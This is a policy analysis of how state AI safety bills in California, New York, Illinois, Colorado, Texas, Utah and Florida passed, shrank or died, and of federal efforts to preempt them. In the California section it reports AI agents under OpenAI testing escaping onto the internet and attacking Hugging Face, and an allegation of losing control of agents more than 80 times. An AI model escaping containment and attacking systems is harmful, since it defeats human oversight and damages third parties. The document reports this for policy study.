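In each of these seven states, a serious AI bill got far enough to attract serious opponents. Comparing them helps explain how such bills pass, shrink or die, but they are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often each outcome happens. They also exclude every state with a divided government and every state where nobody tried to regulate AI.

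### California: a veto, a milder law and a lawsuit

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, sponsored SB 1047, the first major state bill aimed at catastrophic harm from AI. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules if its model then caused a disaster, such as a cyberattack on power plants that did $500 million of damage.

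OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors in startups opposed the bill. Wiener amended it, removing a proposed state regulator among other changes, and Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Some of the most prominent opponents were Democrats in Congress. Pho (2026) writes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in a state bill.

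Both chambers passed SB 1047 by roughly three to one, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of their use and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. An override required the votes of two-thirds of all members in each chamber. The Assembly had fallen short of that when it passed the bill, and California's legislature hasn't overridden a governor in more than four decades.

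Newsom asked a group of academics what the state should do instead. Their report recommended what they called "trust but verify", and in July 2025 Wiener rebuilt another of his bills, SB 53, around it (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The idea is that companies know more than legislators about the risks of their models, so the state should let them design their own precautions, make them publish the details, and check whether they do what they said. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, that the approach also gives the government evidence for writing better rules later.

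SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* describes as death or injury to at least 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law does not require audits. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, interpreted the bill as a retreat by Wiener from telling companies how to operate.

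The legislature weakened the bill further before passing it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of employees who qualify for whistleblower protection. Legislators also limited the duty to report hacking to cases in which someone suffered physical harm, the San Francisco Public Press reported while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

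The hacking amendment turned out to matter in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. California officials said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho reports, and Wiener said Newsom should have signed the original bill. A Newsom spokesperson told Mission Local, which published Pho's article, that the state had designed SB 53 so it could be updated as threats changed. SB 1047 would have required outside audits, but no one can know whether an auditor would have noticed the flaws in OpenAI's test environment. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

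Attorney General Rob Bonta, also a Democrat, sued OpenAI on November 16 without relying on SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute from 1872. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without enough monitoring, misled the public about its safeguards, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. The court has not ruled.

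The suit shows what a state can do to an AI developer without a new statute, but old laws are poorly suited to the job. Bonta has to prove each claim in court after the event. The Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, so 80 incidents counted once each would cost OpenAI at most $200,000. For a large penalty, the court would have to count violations another way, such as by the number of customers misled. An order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

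Bonta also had trouble finding out what had happened. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If true, this is an argument for the broader reporting duty that the legislature had removed.

### New York and Illinois: two laws built on California's

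New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a tougher bill than SB 53, and Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, then weakened it until it was close to SB 53. The bill's sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, were also Democrats. Their early version included mandatory testing and regular outside audits. An American Enterprise Institute article criticized the bill, arguing that the real danger of biological and chemical weapons lay in access to the materials, not in AI.

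In June 2025 the Senate passed the bill 58 to 1 and the Assembly passed it 119 to 22. Democrats held 41 Senate seats, so at least 17 Republican senators voted for it. This version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and other technology interests then tried to stop or weaken New York's RAISE Act. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one industry group alone had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in the state that year.

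In New York a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it early the next year. Hochul used this practice to negotiate a new text that follows SB 53 closely, and she signed the bill in December 2025. The new text has no ban on risky releases, and its maximum fines are 90% lower, but the sponsors kept a deadline for reporting incidents that is shorter than California's. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed the result because it matched existing rules rather than adding to a patchwork of state laws.

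The theory of quiet politics predicts that companies will do better in private negotiations than in public votes, and the RAISE Act fits well. Almost no senator was willing to vote publicly against the strong version, but Hochul and legislative leaders agreed on a weaker one in private. Lobbying may not be the whole reason, though, since Hochul could also have wanted a single standard with California regardless of industry pressure.

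Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, sponsored by two more Democrats, Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech. It copies most of the California and New York laws and adds an annual audit by an outside firm, which neither of those laws requires. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, complained that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without any national standards (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill anyway. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

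OpenAI told an Illinois committee that it still preferred a federal law, but that matching laws in the three states could set a national direction. Legislators estimated that the three states made up about 40% of the American AI market, so a developer could hardly avoid them. For a company that already has to comply in California, a near-copy in Illinois adds little burden and makes a very different law elsewhere less likely. This is probably a large part of why OpenAI changed its position.

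The table compares the three laws, mainly using the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting most serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
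| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for some duties, 2028 for the rest |

Dougherty gives January 1, 2028 as the start date of the Illinois law, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), whistleblower protection and a duty to file company information with the state begin a year earlier. Safety plans and audits are not required until 2028.

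Even the audits check only whether a company followed its own safety plan, so a company could write a weak plan, follow it and pass. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that the next step should be for outsiders to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. The Future of Privacy Forum's analysis suggests that all three states define most reportable incidents by the harm they actually cause. If so, the New York and Illinois laws could miss an attack like the one on Hugging Face, as California's did.

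### Colorado: an AI act that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI Act mainly addressed discrimination, rather than catastrophes, caused by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or medical care. Companies that built or used such "high-risk" systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess each system's effects, and give people a way to appeal. State senator Robert Rodriguez, a Democrat, sponsored the bill, which passed with mostly Democratic votes. Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, had founded internet companies before entering politics. He signed the bill despite expressing "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supported strong rules.

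Legislators gave companies until February 2026 to prepare. Technology companies and other businesses spent much of that time arguing that the duties were too vague and too expensive, and Polis pressed for changes. Legislators tried and failed to amend the act in the regular session of 2025. They couldn't agree on new wording in a special session that August either, so they postponed the act's start date to June 30, 2026.

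In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the act in federal court. The Justice Department, which President Trump had ordered to contest state AI laws, joined the case in April. On the same day Attorney General Phil Weiser, a Democrat, agreed to pause enforcement. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that he confirmed he would not enforce the act that summer while the state prepared its replacement. ComplianceHub.Wiki also describes a court order of April 27 that temporarily blocked enforcement.

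Legislators then passed the replacement, SB 26-189, within weeks. ComplianceHub.Wiki gives the votes as 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, so at least 11 of the 12 Republican senators supported it. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* lists four sponsors, all Democratic leaders, including Rodriguez. Polis signed the bill on May 14, about six weeks before the old act would have taken effect.

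The new law covers the same subject as the old one but requires much less. It applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, and relies on notices, record-keeping and consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it drops the duty to prevent discrimination, which was central to the original. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) found new accommodations for insurers, lenders, schools and health-care businesses. The new law is stricter in at least one respect, because it voids contracts that would shift the cost of a company's own discriminatory use of these tools onto someone else.

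Polis's office called the new law "a model", according to MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026). EPIC complained that the law removed important safety and testing requirements.

The 2024 act was in trouble long before anyone sued, so its end can't be credited to the federal government alone. Polis had doubted the act from the start, and the legislature had already tried to rewrite it twice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that Colorado replaced the act before any court had ruled on the suits' claims. The lawsuit probably weakened the act's defenders in the final negotiations, since they could no longer threaten opponents with enforcement on June 30. Without the lawsuit, Colorado might well have ended up with a similar law or another delay.

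The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's case delays it too. Colorado was the first state to pass a broad AI law, but as of December 2026 it still has none in force.

### Texas: a bill cut down before the vote

The first draft of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, filed in December 2024 by Republican state representative Giovanni Capriglione, looked a lot like Colorado's AI law. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination, carry out regular impact assessments, and tell consumers when AI played a part in a decision about them. Many people in the industry were surprised that a conservative Texan had sponsored such a bill. Business groups and free-market think tanks attacked it as a Democratic idea that would drive investment out of Texas.

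Capriglione replaced it with a much shorter bill, HB 149, in March 2025. It dropped the impact assessments and most of the other duties on private companies. The bill bans developing or using AI for a few purposes, including encouraging people to harm themselves, producing sexual images of children, and discriminating unlawfully. The state has to prove that the company intended the harm, and evidence that a system treats one group worse than another is not enough on its own. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. State agencies have to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

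Very few legislators in either party opposed this version, which passed the House 146 to 3 and the Senate 31 to 0. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Texas has had a general AI law in force for longer than Colorado, but both states have dropped the duty they began with, to look for discrimination and prevent it.

### Utah and Florida: bills that House leaders set aside

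In January 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, introduced a frontier AI bill, the AI Transparency Act (HB 286). It would have required the largest AI companies to publish public safety and child protection plans, and would have protected employees who reported dangers. His announcement in Utah Policy, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, cited 90% support among Utah voters. That figure warrants caution because it comes from the bill's sponsor, but polls elsewhere also find strong Republican support for similar requirements.

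A House committee approved the bill unanimously. Then, in a February 12 memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House had sent the memo to the Republican leader of the state Senate and was pressing Fiefia to abandon the bill.

Casey Snider, the House majority leader, set the bill aside on the floor, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). The Better Utah Institute's bill tracker shows that the bill returned to the House Rules Committee on March 3 and that the Senate took no action. House Speaker Mike Schultz said that he understood the administration's concerns and that legislators would keep studying the subject. Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican,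 had said that "regulation should be left to the states" (Mintz, 2026), but the bill never reached him.

This is one of the clearest cases of the White House stopping a state AI bill. The order of events fits that explanation, the bill had no recorded opposition in committee, and Schultz came close to saying that White House pressure was the reason. Outsiders cannot tell how many House Republicans privately had doubts about the bill and welcomed an excuse not to pass it.

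In Florida, the push came from Governor Ron DeSantis, who asked for an "AI Bill of Rights". Senator Tom Leek, a fellow Republican, sponsored it. Children would have needed a parent's consent to use companion chatbots, and the chatbots would have had to remind users regularly that they were not human. A company that broke the rules and didn't fix the problem within 45 days could have faced fines of $50,000, according to *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (Caputo, 2026). The bill put no safety duties on frontier developers.

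The Florida Senate passed the AI Bill of Rights 35 to 2 on March 4, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Florida AI Bill of Rights 2026*, but the bill died in the House. DeSantis called a special session and released a video that compared technology billionaires to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. On April 28 the Senate passed the bill again, 37 to 1. The only senator to vote no, Republican Erin Grall, thought the bill was too weak and argued that it would persuade parents their children were safe when they weren't (Costeines 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*).

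House Speaker Daniel Perez, another Republican, refused to take it up. He said the matter was "bigger than just one state" and that he hoped Congress would act first, according to the Miami Herald's *GOP-led Florida House plays hardball with DeSantis on AI, medical freedom*. The special session ended without a House vote. WPTV's *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill* found supporters still campaigning a week later, though two attempts had produced no law.

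The Trump administration had contacted Perez to discourage the bill, but the evidence that this pressure stopped it is weaker than in Utah. Perez had long been feuding with DeSantis, and on the same day he also refused to consider the governor's bill on vaccine exemptions. He may have agreed with Trump, or he may have used Trump's position as an excuse to deny DeSantis a win.

### What a Democratic trifecta explains

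The table shows where each state stood in early December 2026.

| State | Party in control | What happened | Law now in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Democratic | Governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed the milder SB 53 | Yes |
| New York | Democratic | Governor signed the RAISE Act after negotiating a weaker text | No, starts in 2027 |
| Illinois | Democratic | Governor signed SB 315 as passed | No, starts in 2027 and 2028 |
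| Colorado | Democratic | Legislature replaced the 2024 act before it started | No, starts in 2027 |
| Texas | Republican | Sponsor removed most duties on companies before passage | Yes |
| Utah | Republican | House leaders set HB 286 aside | None from this bill |
| Florida | Republican | Senate passed the bill twice; House never voted | None from this bill |

Democratic control does seem to explain which states have safety rules for frontier developers. Three of the four Democratic states passed them, and none of the Republican ones did. But some Republican legislators have supported such rules. Every Republican who voted in the Illinois House supported SB 315, and most Republicans in the New York Senate voted for a tougher version of the RAISE Act than the one that became law. The Carnegie Endowment reported that Sarah Lightner, a Republican state representative in Michigan, introduced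 a frontier safety bill there in 2025.

Party control determines who decides whether a bill gets a vote. In New York and Illinois, Democratic leaders brought frontier bills to the floor, and most Republicans voted for them. In Utah and Florida, Republican leaders blocked floor votes on bills that had passed a committee unanimously or the other chamber almost unanimously. This largely fits the theory of agenda control, in which leaders protect their members from votes that split the party, but the Republican leaders also seem to have been avoiding a fight with a president of their own party.

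Democratic control explains much less about how strong a law ends up. Newsom, Hochul and Polis were all Democrats with Democratic legislatures, yet Newsom vetoed a bill, Hochul negotiated a weaker version of another, and Polis spent two years seeking changes to an act he had signed. A governor answers for the whole state's economy and is the obvious person for a company to approach when it hints at leaving. Legislators can also vote more freely for a strict bill when they expect the governor to soften it.

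Illinois is the exception among the four, and it has fewer AI developers to lose than California or New York. That matches research on how policies spread, which finds that fear of losing business holds governments back. But Illinois also acted last. By then its legislators had two laws to copy, and the largest developers were already preparing to comply with both, so Pritzker had less to soften. Four states are too few to separate these explanations.

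Support from a big AI company helps a bill but doesn't guarantee that it becomes law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI backed SB 315. Anthropic had given SB 1047 lukewarm support, and Newsom vetoed it anyway. The theory of unequal influence predicts that laws go about as far as organized business will tolerate, and the three frontier laws mostly fit this prediction. The Illinois audit requirement is a partial exception, because legislators kept it over TechNet's objections, but the companies that will have to pay for the audits did not oppose the bill.

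### Why Republican states find children and deepfakes easier

Utah offers the best comparison, because the same legislature treated AI bills differently within a few weeks. News From The States reported that while HB 286 sat on the House floor, a bill on companion chatbots passed the House and bills against sexual deepfakes advanced. The voters and the party in control were the same for every bill, so neither can explain the difference.

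The outcomes differ partly because of who objects. No one wants to be seen lobbying for people who make sexual deepfakes, but requirements to publish safety plans fall on a few rich companies with lobbyists and allies in the White House. Trump's order also exempted child safety, so Republican legislators could regulate it without defying him. The exemption did not protect HB 286, even though the bill included plans for protecting children, presumably because the bill also covered catastrophic risks from frontier models.

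Trump can't be the whole explanation, because Capriglione cut down the Texas bill nine months before Trump's order. The cuts followed the same pattern, keeping the ban on using AI to make sexual images of children but removing the general duties on developers. Many conservatives are comfortable outlawing a wicked act but much less comfortable making every company file paperwork to show that it is careful. The Texas requirement to prove intent fits that view.

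The small number of proposals also helps explain why most Republican and most Democratic states have no frontier law. By October 2025, MultiState (2025) had found 320 deepfake bills that year but only a dozen AI safety bills, in nine states.

Child safety bills don't always pass either. Florida's bill, which was mostly about children and chatbots, had a popular cause and a Republican governor behind it, but a Republican speaker stopped it. An attorney general doesn't need a speaker's permission to sue, though. In June, five months before California's suit, Attorney General James Uthmeier, a Republican whom DeSantis had appointed, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under existing law. In his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, he accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding its dangers. After the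 Hugging Face attack, Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general, Dave Sunday, joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

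## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Republican leaders in Washington have been trying to override state AI laws since May 2025, but they have not passed a statute that does so. At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether a court would rule on the question before Congress legislated. Each attempt took a different route, which changed who could stop it.

| Attempt | Whose approval it needed | Result |
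|---|---|---|
| Clause in the House budget bill, May 2025 | A majority of the House | Passed 215–214 |
| Condition on grants in the Senate version, June 2025 | 50 senators and the vice president | Struck 99–1 |
| Clause in the defense bill, November–December 2025 | Congressional negotiators, then 60 senators for the whole bill | Left out |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | The president | In force, but cannot repeal state laws |
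| White House legislative framework, March 2026 | Both chambers, including 60 senators | No statute |
| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | A majority of the commissioners | Still a proposal |

### A clause in the House budget bill

On May 11, 2025, Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee published a plan to stop states and local governments from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The text, which appears in IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*, covered AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. It would have suspended rules for hiring software and frontier developers without offering federal rules in their place.

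The committee voted 29 to 24 along party lines on May 14, according to National Law Review's *US House of Representatives Advance Unprecedented 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025). Eight days later the House passed the whole budget bill 215 to 214, as DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) reported.

The bill would have failed if one Republican had switched sides. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said afterward that she would have voted no had she known about the AI clause, the Washington Examiner reported. But House leaders would almost certainly have dropped the clause or found another vote before letting Trump's main tax bill die over it. Greene's complaint is more useful for explaining how the clause got through. Members were voting on taxes and spending, and at least one of them had missed the AI clause, roughly as the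 theory of quiet politics would predict.

The clause might not have survived in court. Hung (2026) examined it under the anti-commandeering doctrine, which lets Congress regulate people and companies but not give orders to state governments. In 2018 the Supreme Court used that doctrine to strike down a federal law that stopped states from legalizing sports betting. The AI clause looked similar because it restricted what states could enforce without imposing any rules on companies. Its defenders could have argued that it gave AI companies a federal right to operate free of state rules, much as Congress did for airline prices in 1978. The clause never became law, so no court ruled on the question.

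### Broadband money as a way around the Byrd rule

The Byrd rule was a serious threat to a flat ban on enforcing state laws in the Senate, because such a ban has little to do with the federal budget. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a funding condition. States that wanted a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure would have to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The $500 million was an addition to a $42.45 billion federal program to extend broadband service, according to Inside Global Tech.

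This gave much influence to the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who advises on the chamber's rules. She approved the clause, then reopened her review and asked for a rewrite, according to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). On June 27 she accepted the revised clause on the condition that it affect only the new money, according to a Democratic statement in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

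Her condition could have made the moratorium on state AI laws fairly weak. Divided evenly among 50 states, $500 million is $10 million each, which California or New York could have refused without much difficulty. The full $42.45 billion is about $849 million each, which a state with many rural homes still waiting for broadband could hardly have refused.

Cruz insisted that only the new money was at stake, and his side described the program as optional in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*. In a June 26 legal memo, Arnold and Bullock (2025) thought a court would most likely read the text as covering all $42.45 billion. Under the last version in the Congressional Record (2025), federal officials could take back "grant funds" from a state that had accepted some of the new money and then enforced an AI law. The phrase "grant funds" did not clearly exclude the state's older grants.

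A maneuver meant to satisfy the parliamentarian turned a dispute about AI into one about rural internet service. Advocacy groups quickly warned states that their existing grants were at risk, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republican senators already objected because their states had AI laws they valued, and that the threat to popular grants gave them another reason. Cruz faced the same objection in Texas, which had just enacted its AI law. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, told voters that his plan was "federal overreach", according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

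### The deal with Marsha Blackburn

Officials from both parties lobbied Congress to drop the clause. Forty state attorneys general signed a letter saying the clause endangered hundreds of existing and pending state laws, according to Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State AI*. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, formerly Trump's press secretary, led a letter from a majority of Republican governors. A statement from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* (Brodkin, 2025), put the number of governors at 17.

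Cruz's clause was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

If all 47 Democrats voted to remove the clause, they would still need four Republicans, because Vice President Vance could break a 50–50 tie in Cruz's favor. The Texas Tribune named four Republicans who firmly opposed the clause: Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. By that count, Cruz could keep the clause by winning back one of them, and he reached a deal with Blackburn over the last weekend of June.

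Blackburn wanted to protect children and Tennessee's musicians, whose voices a state law shields from AI imitation. The compromise cut the moratorium on state AI laws from ten years to five. It exempted general laws on subjects such as child safety online and the use of a person's voice or likeness, but only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". This condition made the exemption much less secure, because an AI company could argue in court that Tennessee's law burdened it too much. Advocacy groups pointed this out, and on the night of June 30, Blackburn backed out of the compromise and joined Cantwell's effort to remove the whole clause.

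Cruz told the Senate that the deal would have "passed easily". Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who had campaigned against the clause, also thought it might have survived a few hours earlier. The count looks closer than Cruz implied. With every Democrat plus Hawley, Paul and Johnson opposed, the vote would have been 50 to 50, and Vance could have broken the tie in the deal's favor. But Susan Collins of Maine co-sponsored the amendment to remove the clause, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). She would have been a 51st opponent, so Cruz would have needed to win over at least one of those four Republicans or a Democrat. The softer text may well have won that vote, but nobody had to declare a position on it.

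### The 99–1 vote

At 4:04 a.m. on July 1, during an all-night session of votes on the budget bill, Cruz rose to withdraw the compromise. He suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would not record how each senator voted. He said many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. The amendment passed 99 to 1, with Cruz voting to remove his own clause. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who also voted against the whole budget bill that day, cast the only vote to keep it, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025).

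That vote came after Cruz had given up, so it does not show near-unanimous agreement, though opponents of preemption often cite it as proof. Senators who liked the moratorium on state AI laws could no longer save it, and voting to keep it would have given future opponents material for an advertisement about children and chatbots. The next recorded vote, on tax credits for wind and solar power, split 47 to 53 along party lines, so senators were not setting aside party differences in general.

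Before the vote, roughly 52 senators appeared to oppose the clause: the 47 Democrats (if all of them opposed it), the four Republicans named by The Texas Tribune, and Collins. Some of the other Republicans must have shared their governors' doubts. John Cornyn, Cruz's fellow Texan, worried about what the clause would do to their state's new law, though he was also reluctant to see Congress regulate AI. But the later attempts at preemption make more sense if the number of senators firmly opposed to it was closer to 52 than to 99.

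The senators removed the ten-year version. Communications Daily called it the five-year version, but the Congressional Record shows that Cruz had withdrawn the five-year text before the vote.

The clause could have faced opposition in the House even if the Senate had kept it. Greene and some other members of the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, wanted it removed. The House accepted the Senate's bill 218 to 214 on July 3, with two Republicans opposed, and Trump signed it the next day, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. If two more Republicans had switched to voting no, the vote would have tied and the bill would have failed. Greene might have backed down under pressure from Trump, as members often do, but Senate Republicans who cared mainly about tax cuts had little reason to risk the bill for Cruz.

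### The defense bill

Trump's views during the summer fight were mostly relayed by others. On the night the Blackburn deal fell apart, Cruz reported that the president had called it "terrific". In November 2025, Trump himself declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as Jung recounts. On November 19, Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans were circulating new preemption language that they hoped to attach to the annual defense bill.

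A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders on November 25 to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported that they warned about AI-assisted scams, chatbots that engage children in "highly inappropriate ways" and AI outputs that feed delusions. They also argued that broad preemption could stop states from responding quickly to new dangers.

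Negotiators left preemption out of the defense bill. This time the filibuster mattered directly, because Republicans needed Democratic votes to pass the bill. Republican leaders faced opposition from Democrats, who might hold up the whole bill, and from Republicans who sided with their governors. There was no recorded vote on the preemption clause, so nobody outside the negotiations can say which group did more to stop it.

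Preemption lost in closed talks as well as in a publicized vote, which is a problem for the theory of quiet politics. But the closed talks also drew public attention, because the press was reporting on them by mid-November and the attorneys general had their letter ready within a week.

### The executive order

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The order gave his officials a series of tasks, most with deadlines. The tasks and deadlines in the table come from the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and most of the outcomes come from Jung, who checked on progress in June.

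| Official or agency | Task | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Done on January 9 |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state AI laws | March 11 | Not published by June 22 |
| Commerce Department | Bar states with such laws from some broadband money | March 11 | Not published by June 22 |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a disclosure standard that overrides state ones | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list in June |
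| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | March 11 | Proposal on July 1 |
| White House advisers | Recommend legislation to Congress | None | Framework on March 20 |

The broadband penalty revived an idea the Senate had rejected five months earlier. It covers "non-deployment" funds, money left in the same $42.45 billion program for purposes other than building networks. Trump also told every department to consider making states' discretionary grants conditional on a promise not to enforce conflicting AI laws during the grant period. Congress can attach such conditions to federal money, within limits, but an agency needs authority from Congress to do so. The broadband penalty therefore applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

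The order's exemptions are narrower than many state legislators seem to have assumed. They cover child safety, data center infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI, but they appear only in the section on recommending legislation, so they limit only what White House advisers may ask Congress to preempt. They don't stop the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from putting one on its list. Still, it would be politically odd for Trump's lawyers to attack the kind of law he had promised to leave alone.

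The missed deadlines suggest that the order was hard to carry out. Without the Commerce Department's list, the broadband penalty had no official targets and the Federal Communications Commission had no deadline to act. The order could still discourage states from passing AI laws in the meantime, because legislators can't be sure that a new law won't end up on the list and lose their state a grant.

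### Acting without a statute

Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, responded within days that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". That is correct, as the first section explained, and the order's drafters seem to have known it. They relied on powers the government already had, chiefly the power to sue. Some of the arguments they told the task force to use are stronger than others.

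One argument against state AI laws is that they unconstitutionally regulate commerce beyond the state's borders. The Supreme Court made that argument much harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though nearly all of the pork came from other states. By the same reasoning, California can probably set some conditions on AI models sold to Californians.

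A free speech argument looks more promising for the administration. Trump told the Commerce Department to look for laws that force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Laws such as California's SB 53 mostly require companies to disclose information. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and other contested content. But a court might see reports on dangerous capabilities differently, because they are closer to ordinary product safety information.

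These federal efforts have not produced a ruling on whether a state AI law is valid, although Jung counts the Justice Department's intervention in Colorado as the task force's first win.

On March 20 the White House published its legislative framework, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Jung reads it as a return to Congress after the limits of lawsuits and agency action had become clear. Congress has not passed a statute in response.

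The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comment on a statement about implied preemption. Its theory is that state anti-discrimination laws can conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. If a state law pushes a developer to change an AI system's accurate answer because it works against a protected group, the theory holds that the changed answer is false and that giving it to consumers is deceptive. Under this theory, the developer can't obey both laws, so the federal law overrides the state one.

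The theory has weak points at almost every step. A developer can often avoid discrimination without making a system's outputs false, for instance by no longer scoring job applicants on a factor unrelated to the job. Many of the outputs are ratings or predictions, which are not simply true or false. A company that tells its customers how it adjusts the results can also credibly deny deceiving them.

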